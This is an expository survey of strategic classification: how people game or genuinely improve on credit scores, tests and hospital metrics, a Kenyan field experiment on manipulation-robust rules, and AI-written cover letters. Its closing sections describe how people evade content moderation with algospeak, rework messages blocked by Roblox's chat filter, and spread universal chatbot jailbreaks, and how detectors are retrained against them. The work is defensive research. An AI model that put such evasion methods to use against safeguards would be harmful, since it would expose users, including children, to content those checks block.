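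Suppose approval is worth 1. Gaming costs 0.1 and adds 0 to 10 points, while improvement costs 0.4 and adds 10 to 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone 2 points below the cut-off games, because gaming succeeds 80% of the time for an average net gain of 0.7, while improvement always succeeds and nets 0.6. Someone 5 points short improves, because gaming nets only 0.4 on average and improvement still nets 0.6. Beyond 16 points short, neither is worth the cost. Gaming is therefore most attractive just below the cut-off. If improvement costs enough, nobody chooses it at any distance.

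Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under some conditions on how scores are distributed, a firm that anticipates gaming and improvement sets a higher cut-off than one that does not. Where improvement is easy enough, the higher cut-off leads more people to improve. It also reduces successful gaming by unqualified people, but increases gaming by qualified people whose scores understate their ability.

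In a single round, if gaming and effort raise the score equally and gaming is cheaper, nobody has a reason to improve. Repetition can change this, because skill lasts. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study people who move up or down a ladder of tests. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one, and γ the share of skill that survives until then. A unit of skill gained now saves γ units of effort next time, so improvement is possible only if

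(1 − βγ) × cost of improvement < cost of gaming.

If β and γ are both 0.9, the bracket is 0.19, and improvement can cost up to about five times as much as gaming. If both are 0.5, improvement can cost up to about 1.33 times as much.

The cut-offs also have to be set correctly. If a test is so hard that keeping up the required skill takes more effort than passing is worth, people game it or give up. If passing brings advantages that build skill anyway, such as more attention from a teacher, a test can also be too easy, and people may improve part of the way and fake the rest. Huang and colleagues show that with well-spaced levels, people can climb as high as the designer likes by honest effort alone. The companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), shows that with badly chosen levels, people with no real qualification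 can reach very high levels by gaming.

In a thesis, Naggita studies how a bank can make as many good loans as possible without making any bad ones, when some applicants would take a money-management course and others would just rearrange their card spending. If the bank has a fixed list of possible criteria and knows how each applicant would respond, the problem is easy. The bank starts with the whole list and lets everyone meet the criterion that is easiest for them. It deletes any criterion that someone met without becoming creditworthy, and repeats until everyone who meets a criterion becomes creditworthy. Each deletion is necessary, because the same person would still game that criterion if the bank shortened the list but kept it. But if the bank accepts a few bad loans in return for more good ones, finding the best list is computationally intractable in general.

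*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* makes improvement a matter of chance. Anyone who moves to new features takes on the repayment odds that went with those features before. If 100 applicants with a 40% chance of repaying move to features that go with 70%, then 40 would have repaid anyway, 30 become able to repay, and 30 still default. The best cut-off is then between the one that ignores responses and the stricter one that treats every response as gaming. A simulation with US census income data compared three linear classifiers:

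| Classifier | People who changed their features | People who became qualified | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Treats all responses as gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Allows for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

In the simulation, treating every response as gaming discouraged many people who would have become qualified. But the simulation generated the new outcomes using the model's assumption that people who change their features become as likely to repay as people who already had those features. That assumption is wrong for a feature such as the number of credit accounts, and a lender who relied on it would approve people who were no more likely to repay than before.

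### What the changes do to the data

In the savings example, gaming weakened the link between features and repayment, but real saving did not. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning method that accounts for both changes in features and the changes in outcomes they cause.

Many real responses fall between gaming and genuine improvement. Shavit and colleagues mention insurers that charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. The course may teach people to drive safely, or it may attract people who were already careful. Suppose both are true. Before the discount, 5% of those who took the course had an accident each year, against 10% of other drivers. The discount then attracts ordinary drivers, and the course cuts their accident rate from 10% to 8%. The newcomers now drive more safely, but the accident rate among course-takers rises because the newcomers still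 have more accidents than the careful drivers who took the course before. A monitor who treats a weaker link between the course and safe driving as proof of gaming would wrongly conclude that the newcomers were gaming the discount.

A rate of 8% among newcomers could also mean that 40% of them became as safe as the original group, while the other 60% took the course for the discount and learned nothing. The average would be the same if everyone had improved a little.

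### Hard cases

Someone who clears their credit card every month may still show a high balance if the bank reports it before the payment date. Paying a day before the bank reports does not change their chance of repaying a loan, so by the causal test it is gaming, but it can make the data more accurate. Suppose 1,000 applicants have high reported balances. Half clear their cards every month and 2% of them default, while the other half carry real debt and 10% default, so the group as a whole defaults at 6%. If only the first half pay early, they join the low-balance applicants, who default at a similar rate, and the remaining high-balance group defaults at 10%. The balance now predicts repayment better. If people with real debt borrow money to lower their balance on the reporting day, the low-balance group gains people who default at 10%, and the balance predicts repayment less well.

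**Retaking an admissions test.** Podimata lists retaking the GRE, a test for graduate school, among the ways applicants adapt. A student who studies between attempts may improve, but a second attempt is also another chance to be lucky. If luck moves scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, the better of two attempts averages about 11 points higher than a single one, even if the student has learned nothing. When only some applicants retake the test, those who learned nothing will tend to do worse later than others with the same score. When everyone retakes it, all scores rise by about the same amount, and the ranking becomes slightly more reliable because the better of two scores varies less by chance than a single score. A college could then raise its cut-off by that amount without choosing applicants less accurately.

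**Coaching.** Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of testing want the first three, which are teaching more, working harder and working more effectively. Cheating is at the opposite extreme, and reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between. Coaching that teaches the subject should also raise marks on a different test of the same material, but tricks that exploit one test's format should not. Coaching in the format can still make scores more accurate if it helps students who knew the material but had never seen that kind of question.

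Suppose a regulator divides a hospital's deaths by the number predicted from its patients' recorded diagnoses. A hospital with 50 deaths and 50 predicted deaths has a ratio of 1. If its staff start recording every secondary illness, the prediction may rise to 62.5 and the ratio fall to 0.8, although no patient has received better care. In the data, patients appear sicker, and fewer die at each recorded level of sickness. If the added diagnoses are true, the records are better, but the comparison is still unfair to hospitals that record less, because the regulator built its formula on less complete records. Fuller notes may also help the next doctor, which would be a real improvement.

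**A true claim reworded to fit the rule.** A disabled person may write on a benefit application that they can walk 50 metres, and be refused because the benefit is for people who cannot do so repeatedly. If they are unable to walk that far repeatedly, they can add this and qualify. This counts as gaming under the causal test because their entitlement has not changed, but the decision is now correct. The wording becomes a better sign of entitlement while only entitled people use it, but becomes less reliable once people who can walk further copy it.

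In the card, hospital and benefit cases, the original feature measured the person or the patients poorly. Like gaming, correcting it does not change the outcome, but it can strengthen the link between the feature and the outcome. A monitor therefore needs to check whether the original figure was accurate as well as whether the outcome changed.

### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Miller and colleagues concede that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. They cite Malte Ziewitz's research on search engine optimisation, which examines how some ways of raising a site's ranking come to seem ethical and others not. They also cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule that affects them. Someone misjudged by a crude proxy may have no other way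 to get a fair decision.

One reply is that the causal definition depends only on whether the outcome changed, not on whether anyone behaved badly. Paying a card early and inventing an income both count as gaming, though only the second is dishonest. Another reply is that gaming can hurt people who had no part in it. A retrained model refuses the honest savers, for example, and people who lack the means to game may also lose out to those who have them.

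Both replies have limits. The decision-maker chooses the outcome, so the definition is neutral only once that choice is made. A lender may care about repayment, while an applicant cares about getting a loan on terms they can afford. The decision rule can also contribute to the harm to others. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a stricter cut-off leads qualified people to game because their scores understate what they can do.

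Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case from Virginia Eubanks's writing on a risk-assessment tool in child welfare. The tool counts a family's use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, so parents may avoid help they need for fear that the agency will label them high risk. If going without that help does nothing to make the child safer, their choice is gaming under the causal test. But the agency chose to count the use of services, and the family is harmed as a result.

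## How strongly do real people respond to a scoring rule?

To use the models above, a lender has to know how hard it is for applicants to change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment in Nairobi, used the measurements to train decision rules, and then paid people according to those rules. They know of no earlier work that tested a strategy-robust rule on real people.

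The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit, small loans that people take out through a phone app. The lender's app collects data on how the applicant uses the phone, and a model turns the data into a credit score. CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, estimated in 2018 that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money themselves. Instead, their app predicted a fact about each person, such as income, and paid more to people with higher predicted incomes.

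### Paying people to change one habit at a time

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded when they made calls and sent texts, which apps they opened, the battery level and roughly where they went. The researchers built more than 1,000 features from these records. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, and a week later participants received their earnings by mobile money.

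Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) spent the first 19 weeks of their experiment measuring how hard it was for participants to change their behaviour. An updated appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives the procedure. In a typical week, about a third of participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they used their phones without an incentive to change. For each of the others, the app randomly chose one behaviour and a price for it. For example, one challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few prices were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

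Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their behaviour is a response to the price. If participants had picked their own challenges, talkative people might have picked the ones about calls. In the quadratic-cost model, a price of β raises a behaviour by β/C, so dividing the price by the rise gives the cost C. If a price of 2 cents led people to make 4 more calls a week, C would be 2/4 = 0.5.

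The table shows some of the estimates. The last column applies the formula to a price of one cent for each action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost C | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| A call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
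| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Calling is about 14 times as hard to change as texting. By the same formula, ten extra texts cost a person the equivalent of 1.75 cents in effort and money, and ten extra calls cost 24 cents. People also found it easier to make more calls than to receive more. Some measures that summarise a whole week, such as average call length, hardly moved. The estimated costs of changing them run into the millions, partly because the estimation method treats a behaviour as hard to change unless the data show otherwise.

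Single estimates are less certain than they look in the table. In a simpler analysis, a one-cent price raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, but the standard error was 16, so the data on texts alone can't rule out zero effect. Together, though, the responses were far too large to be due to chance.

Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them. Most such side effects were too small or too uncertain to measure, so the researchers set all side effects to zero when they built their rules.

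Someone at the 90th percentile of ability could change a behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technology skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so most of the variation came from differences that the researchers could not observe.

### Guessing who earns more

In the last eight weeks, participants faced rules like those of a digital lender. A challenge might offer up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Others rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was married, had advanced technology skills or scored above the median on an intelligence test.

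The researchers trained two rules for each target. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that fits a linear formula and drops features that add little. The strategy-robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. Each rule had at most three features so people could read it on a small screen.

For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It paid nothing for texts received and deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text, because the number of evening texts is slightly harder to change.

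The app randomly assigned participants to a standard or a robust rule, and to a hidden or a disclosed version of it. Participants always saw the goal and the maximum reward. If the rule was disclosed, they also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The formula gave amounts such as 1 shilling for every 10 texts because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals. Nobody received a hidden rule for a target after seeing a disclosed one for it.

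Participants who did not know the formula often guessed wrong. Across all the challenges, 38.5% of the average changes were in the direction the rule rewarded when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. In the income challenge, participants with hidden rules made about 5 fewer calls a week and sent about 12 more texts, both of which lowered their payment. Those with disclosed rules made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, because fewer than 100 people a week faced each version of the challenge. The pooled figures from all the challenges are therefore better evidence.

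### What disclosure cost

The researchers defined an ideal payment for each participant. For income, it rose in proportion to the person's earnings up to 1,000 shillings, which about the top tenth received. For a yes-or-no target, such as being married, it was 1,000 shillings or nothing. A rule's error is the typical gap between its payments and the ideal ones, measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large gaps. The table pools all the targets.

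| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Expected error if people see the formula and respond | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. They also report that moving from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one would have raised the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The robust rule's error was 11.3% higher when disclosed than when hidden.

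When people could see the formula, the robust rule did better by $0.51, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. When the rules were hidden, the gap was $0.07, which could easily be chance. In the income challenge alone, the robust rule did better by $0.19, but with so few participants this could also be chance.

Estimates of how much each rule lost from disclosure changed between drafts. The 2020 draft gave 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. The 2025 draft gave 23% and 9.3%, which remain current because the August 2026 appendix reports the same error figures. In every draft, the robust rule lost less than half as much as the standard rule.

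A check in the appendix supports the robust rule's advantage but makes it less certain how much disclosure increases error. The check leaves out participants who had been paid in the first stage for the same behaviours that a rule later used, since this practice might have changed how they responded. Among the remaining participants, the robust rule still had a lower error than the standard rule when both were disclosed ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard rule's error was now higher when it was hidden ($5.12) than when it was disclosed. The hidden figure has a standard error of $0.45, so this reversal may be noise.

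The choice of targets affects how far the result applies elsewhere. The researchers favoured targets for which the two rules differed substantially, and they note that such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones. A lender whose standard rule already relies on behaviours that are hard to change would gain less from a robust rule.

The phone data also predicted some targets poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores. A rule that weak is only about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount, so a little gaming could make it worse than having no rule. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to a rule than about whether phone data are worth using to estimate income.

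During the experiment, a server failure wiped out one week of data, and a programming error slightly distorted how the early robust rules allowed for differences between people. The researchers calculated that the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement that their final method would have predicted. Some participants also dropped out, leaving about 970 active in January 2020. Participants agreed to take part each week before they saw their challenge, so they could not accept or refuse based on the rule they had drawn, but they could still fail to upload their data afterwards.

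### Outside the experiment

Evidence about how people respond to real credit scores is less direct. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study an African digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which hoping for larger digital loans was among the five most common reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account.

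The fraudster did not intend to repay, but someone who saves more to qualify for a bigger loan may be gaming the score or genuinely improving. A survey about motives cannot show which.

The 2023 draft adds that several digital lenders restricted lending after people manipulated their systems, and that a web search found the phrase "hack your credit score" on more than 50,000 sites. The search result suggests that people want to raise their scores, but it doesn't show how many succeed or how much less accurate the scores become. The smooth distribution of FICO scores around the 620 cut-off in 2003 is a reason for caution, because widespread and precise gaming should have left a jump there.

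Welfare programmes provide some firmer numbers. The 2020 draft of Björkegren and colleagues cites an experiment in Indonesia in which a question about flat-screen televisions in a government census led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. It also cites a study of a Colombian programme in which manipulation reached a value equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility formula. The people gaming that formula were therefore not necessarily the people being scored.

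### People who misread the rule

Participants in Kenya who saw the formula mostly moved in the right direction, but they may not have divided their effort well. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who know which features count but misjudge how much each one counts.

In a user study, participants had a limited budget for raising features that an algorithm scored. The amount of budget needed for each further increase rose in three steps, so putting the whole budget into one feature was not the best choice. Participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. The bias grew when the algorithm used more features or when its weights were more unequal. When the weights were similar, some people put extra effort into whichever feature started lowest, as a student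 might work on their weakest subject even if every subject counts the same.

To model this, Ebrahimi and colleagues borrow a formula that psychologists use to describe how people misjudge probabilities. The feature weights add up to 1, so the researchers can treat them like probabilities. The formula replaces a probability z with exp(−(−ln z)^γ), where a smaller γ means a stronger bias. Suppose a score is 0.7 times a main feature plus 0.3 times a second feature. With γ = 0.5, a person sees the main weight as exp(−√0.357) ≈ 0.55 and the second as the remaining 0.45.

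The effects depend on where a person starts. Suppose the cut-off is 50 and effort depends on the straight-line distance moved, so people raise each feature in proportion to the weight they think it has. The table shows four invented applicants who all think the weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

| Main feature | Second feature | True score | Score the applicant believes | What the applicant does | True score afterwards |
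|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 57 | 48.6 | 50.4 | Nothing | 48.6, refused |
| 30 | 50 | 36.0 | 39.0 | Raises the features by 12.0 and 9.8 | 47.3, refused |
| 50 | 30 | 44.0 | 41.0 | Raises the features by 9.8 and 8.0 | 53.3, approved |
| 57 | 40 | 51.9 | 49.4 | Raises the features by 0.7 and 0.6 | 52.6, approved |

The first two applicants are strong on the feature they overrate, so they think they are closer to the cut-off than they are. One makes no effort, and the other works hard and still fails. The last two are strong on the feature they underrate. The third moves about 60% further than necessary, and the fourth had already qualified. Ebrahimi and colleagues also identify people who give up because they wrongly believe the cut-off is out of reach, and people who try even though they cannot reach it.

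People who make such mistakes are worse at gaming a rule, but Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that the mistakes can also hurt the lender. Suppose most reliable borrowers resemble the first two applicants and most unreliable ones resemble the third. Then the reliable borrowers fall short, while the unreliable ones overshoot and get loans. The lender would have made better decisions if everyone had understood the rule.

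This finding matters for laws that require companies to explain automated decisions. Software that explains a model often lists the importance of each feature, and participants in the study misjudged this kind of information, so someone who receives an accurate explanation may still put their effort into the wrong thing.

In 2026, Lv and colleagues built a classifier that accounts for three biases at once, motivated partly by Ebrahimi and colleagues' user study. The first is loss aversion, which makes effort feel greater than it is. If people weigh effort at 1.25 times its real size, a change that gains 9 for an effort of 8 feels like a loss of 1, so they don't make it. The second is a distorted view of probabilities. With a typical setting of the paper's formula, people treat a 5% chance of approval as 13% and an 80% chance as 60%. The third is that people know their own position only roughly,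 as when a student knows only that a mark was between 70 and 80.

Lv and colleagues tested the new classifier on five real datasets and one artificial one, with simulated people. An ordinary strategy-robust classifier, which expects rational responses, lost 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated people had biases. The new classifier was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the ordinary one with the same biased population, and from about 3 points less accurate to 1 point more accurate when everyone was rational.

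These results show how much worse a classifier could perform with a wrong model of behaviour, but not how biased loan applicants are, because the simulated people followed the same psychological theory that the classifier had learned to expect. A lender would still need to measure its own applicants' biases. Lv and colleagues propose estimating them from pairs of records that show each person's features before and after manipulation, but a lender often has only the second record.

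### When a good cover letter became cheap

The experiments so far measured how people respond to a rule when responding takes a given amount of effort. AI writing tools reduced that effort. A cover letter tailored to a job used to take time, so employers could treat it as a sign that the applicant was able and interested. Once a program could write such a letter in seconds, applicants could send one for every job.

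*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs and attach a cover letter to each bid. The site had introduced an AI tool that drafts the letters, and the study compares workers with and without access to it, before and after its launch. It measures tailoring, meaning how closely each letter matches the job advertisement. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by about half, and employers began to rely more on workers' job histories.

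Employers, not a model, judged the letters in this study. Applicants had no published formula that rewarded tailoring, and employers could revise what they inferred from a good letter without retraining anything. The study therefore tests the effect of easy manipulation on a signal, not how people respond to a classifier. Tailored letters would become less informative in the same way for a résumé filter that has learned to reward them, but the filter might keep rewarding them until someone noticed.

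The employers' response also resembles how the Kenyan method changed the income rule. The method moved weight away from texts, which are easy to change, and employers shifted their attention from letters to past work, which is harder to fake. However, a shift like this can hurt newcomers, who have no history on the site.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used data from the same website to estimate who loses. They modeled how workers put effort into applications and how employers judge ability from them, and fitted the model to data from before AI writing tools spread. They then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since a fall of about half suggests that letters have kept some of their value.

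### Where the rational-agent model holds

Some of the standard assumptions fit the data from Kenya well. Quadratic costs imply that doubling the payment for a behaviour doubles the response, which was roughly true. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, in nearly the proportion that the model assumes.

People responded less when the app deducted money for a behaviour than when it paid for one. The model predicts responses of equal size, and loss aversion, the usual psychological alternative, would suggest a stronger response to deductions. The result fits neither, but few participants faced deductions, so this is a weak test of both.

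The assumption that people know the rule mattered more. When rules were hidden, assuming that nobody changed their behaviour best predicted which rules would do well. When rules were disclosed, that assumption predicted poorly, and the model with strategic responses did better. This supports the standard model for published rules, but suggests that it should not be applied unchanged to rules people have to guess.

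The model overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rule, its prediction of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works mainly by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, rather than by predicting exactly how much gaming will occur. The predictions also depend on a setting for how much people differ, which the researchers chose after the experiment so that the final method would produce rules similar to those they had used.

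The model's predictions depended on that setting. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences between people, the model predicted the performance of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody responded. Its predictions also got worse when they set the differences too high. This fits the earlier point that a lender can correct for gaming if everyone moves equally far, but not if people differ in ways it cannot see.

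Differences in people's ability to game a rule do not always make it less accurate. In a simulation in the appendix, the people who found gaming easiest were also the ones the policymaker wanted to reward. Even a standard rule became more accurate after people gamed it, because gaming helped identify them. The robust method used this by putting more weight on the easily changed feature. A lender could benefit in the same way only if skilled gamers were also better borrowers, and the example of the fraudster with 30 SIM cards suggests they may not be.

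Few lenders could pay more than a thousand people to change their phone habits for months. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers and 13 of them experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the same prices. One survey worker suggested phoning a friend and leaving the line open all day. The respondents expected calls to be only about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, but the experiment found they were about 14 times as hard. Still, in simulations of the income rule, using the guesses gave about four-fifths of the improvement that came from using the experiment's measurements. For the intelligence rule, neither made much difference.

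## How do people adapt to content moderation and chatbot safeguards?

Platforms use classifiers to decide which posts may appear, and AI companies use them to decide which requests a chatbot should answer. People adapt to these classifiers too. A loan applicant changes what the lender sees in order to get a loan, whereas someone who evades a content filter wants the filtered material itself, either to publish it or to get it from a chatbot.

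People who evade content moderation rarely have a reason to genuinely improve. A moderation rule is meant to predict whether a message is harmful, so improvement would mean making the message harmless. A borrower who pays off debt to get a loan also benefits from having less debt, but someone who wants to threaten another player gains nothing by sending a friendly message instead. Nearly every change an evader makes is therefore gaming.

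Disguise also reduces the benefit of evading detection. In the standard model, approval is worth the same whatever features the applicant shows. But a disguised threat is worth less to its sender if the victim can't understand it, and a disguised spam email still has to sell its product.

A wording that gets past a filter works for everyone who copies it, whereas an applicant who borrows from a relative for the day of the bank statement helps only their own application. If one person takes seven hours to find the wording and 1,000 people use it, the search averages about 25 seconds per user. But sharing the wording can also expose it to defenders, who can read the same forums as evaders.

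People evading a filter also learn faster than the participants in the Kenyan experiment who faced a hidden rule. Those participants mostly changed their behaviour in the wrong direction and found out only when the week's payment arrived, whereas someone whose message is blocked knows within seconds and can try again.

### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people alter to avoid automated moderation while keeping it understandable to readers. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), citing a 2023 study of TikTok by Steen and colleagues, gives the example of users who write "leg booty community" for "LGBT community". Unlike a secret code, algospeak is meant to be understood by as many people as possible.

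Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the choice this creates. Let d stand for how heavily a writer alters a message, U(d) for the share of readers who still understand it, and D(d) for the chance that the filter catches it. Both fall as d rises. The writer picks the d that makes

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

as large as possible. This is a best response in which the cost of manipulation is lost readers. Fillies and colleagues propose that understanding falls along an S-shaped curve,

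U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where β is the strength of alteration at which half the readers lose the meaning, and α sets how suddenly they lose it. Beyond β, most readers can no longer follow, and algospeak turns into a code for insiders.

As an invented example, suppose half the readers lose the meaning at strength 4, the filter's detection rate follows a curve of the same shape, and α is 2 for both curves. The table shows the writer's best choice against three filters.

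| Strength at which the filter misses half | Writer's best strength | Readers who understand | Chance of getting past the filter | Share of readers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 5 | 12% | 12% | 1% |

The writer's reach depends on how much better readers are than the filter at working out altered text. Shared slang widens this gap. If the readers belong to a community that can follow alterations up to strength 6, a writer facing the middle filter again reaches 78% of them.

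To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one in seven ways at five strengths, which gave 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item was misinformation, as a filter would, and tried to restore the original words, as a reader would. Detection fell significantly with heavier alteration in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, and understanding fell in 33.

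In these results, evaders had little room to avoid detection while staying readable. Based on the fitted curves, hiding half the sentences from a model acting as a filter took between 1.7 and 3.7 code words, depending on the model, but about one code word was enough to halve the model's success as a reader. Simple respellings stayed readable, but most models still detected them.

People may be better readers than the models were, because the models had to restore each word almost exactly, while a person can often get the gist without doing so. People who already use a code word also don't have to guess its meaning. The sentences were all in English, on one subject, and written by researchers, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for the point where real readers give up.

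Filters also change the language of the posts they target. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, describe a cycle in posts that glorify eating disorders. When a platform bans a term, users invent variants. When it bans the variants, they switch to ordinary words that the platform can't block without also blocking harmless posts. In short videos, the message may come from the combination of picture, song and caption, each harmless on its own. The paper proposes a dataset that experts would keep up to date, and it doesn't measure how fast the cycle moves.

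When people invent a new spelling to evade a filter, the spelling is missing from the filter's training data, but readers who understand it would judge the post the same way they judged it with the old spelling. This resembles a covariate shift. When people instead give an ordinary word a new meaning, they change what the word predicts. This is a concept shift, and old examples of the word now cause the filter to make errors.

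Harmless users also reword their posts. The TikTok users in the example were naming a community, and they had reason to alter the name if they expected the filter to remove posts that broke no rule. This is gaming under the causal test, because the post was equally harmless before and after the change. But like the benefit claimant who rewords a true claim, these users may be correcting for an error in the filter. A filter that treats altered spelling as a sign of harm would penalize them, and a monitor who measures harmful evasion by counting altered spellings would overestimate it.

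### What Roblox players did after a message was blocked

Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied evasion in real conversations on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Its chat filter replaces text it flags as unsafe with hash marks, so players can see which part it blocked.

Roblox doesn't give researchers direct access to chat, so the team recorded the screen on public servers of four popular games, each at two age settings, for 336 hours in 2024 and 2025. Software turned the images into text and recovered about 92% of the messages in a sample that the team also transcribed by hand. The team collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked part of 88,273 of these messages, about 4%.

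To see what the filter missed, the researchers grouped the messages into blocks of 50 and had a language model pick out blocks that looked unsafe. They read 440 of these and judged 322 to be unsafe. The blocks included grooming, sexual content, bullying, threats and requests for personal details. In a check against hand-labelled blocks, the language model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones, so more harmful chat probably got through than the study found.

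To study evasion, the researchers chose users with at least seven masked messages, including people from different games and people whom the filter blocked more and less often. They kept adding users until new ones revealed no new kinds of evasion, which took 94 users and 12,612 messages. Many of these users resent blocked content in a different form. Some tried several versions in a row, and one remarked on the filter while looking for a version it would let through. Roblox appeared to judge messages largely one at a time, which made it harder to catch meaning that emerged over a conversation.

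This is unusually good evidence that people are responding to a rule, because the filter blocks a message and the same person reworks it a few lines later. An outside trend could hardly explain that sequence. In most data, a monitor sees only that inputs have changed since last year.

The sample can't show how common this is, because the researchers picked people whom the filter had blocked repeatedly. Someone who gave up after one block would not have qualified. The researchers also saw only the filtered messages, so they had to infer the hidden words from context. Some of the blocked messages may have been harmless, since the filter also hides personal details such as names.

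A small number of users sent most of the masked messages, so Kaushik and colleagues suggest running slower checks of whole conversations only on users the filter has already blocked many times. This would take far fewer resources than checking every conversation that way.

### Ten months of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. A universal jailbreak works with many different harmful requests, so people can pass it around. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their detector is a small language model that reads each prompt before the chatbot does and labels it a jailbreak or harmless. A company can update a small detector much more often than it can retrain the chatbot.

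The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones. The benign prompts come from a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from internet forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked these by hand.

The other 3,000 simulate the jailbreaks people might have used each day. JailbreakChat was a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 distinct jailbreaks that met their criteria. They drew ten prompts for each day, assuming that half of users are novices, who pick jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, and half are experienced, who pick them in proportion to how fast they are gaining votes. For example, if one jailbreak has 300 votes and gains 2 a day, while another has 100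 and gains 8 a day, novices choose the older one 75% of the time and experienced users 20% of the time, so it makes up 47.5% of that day's draws on average. The team then added a harmful question to every prompt that lacked one.

A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on its own labels for the new prompts, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the one without retraining missed about 4%. Having people label every prompt instead gave no better result.

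Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise nearly all of this week's. It worked less well when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. With that start and a looser false alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector retrained on its own labels missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, while one retrained on human labels missed 0.2%.

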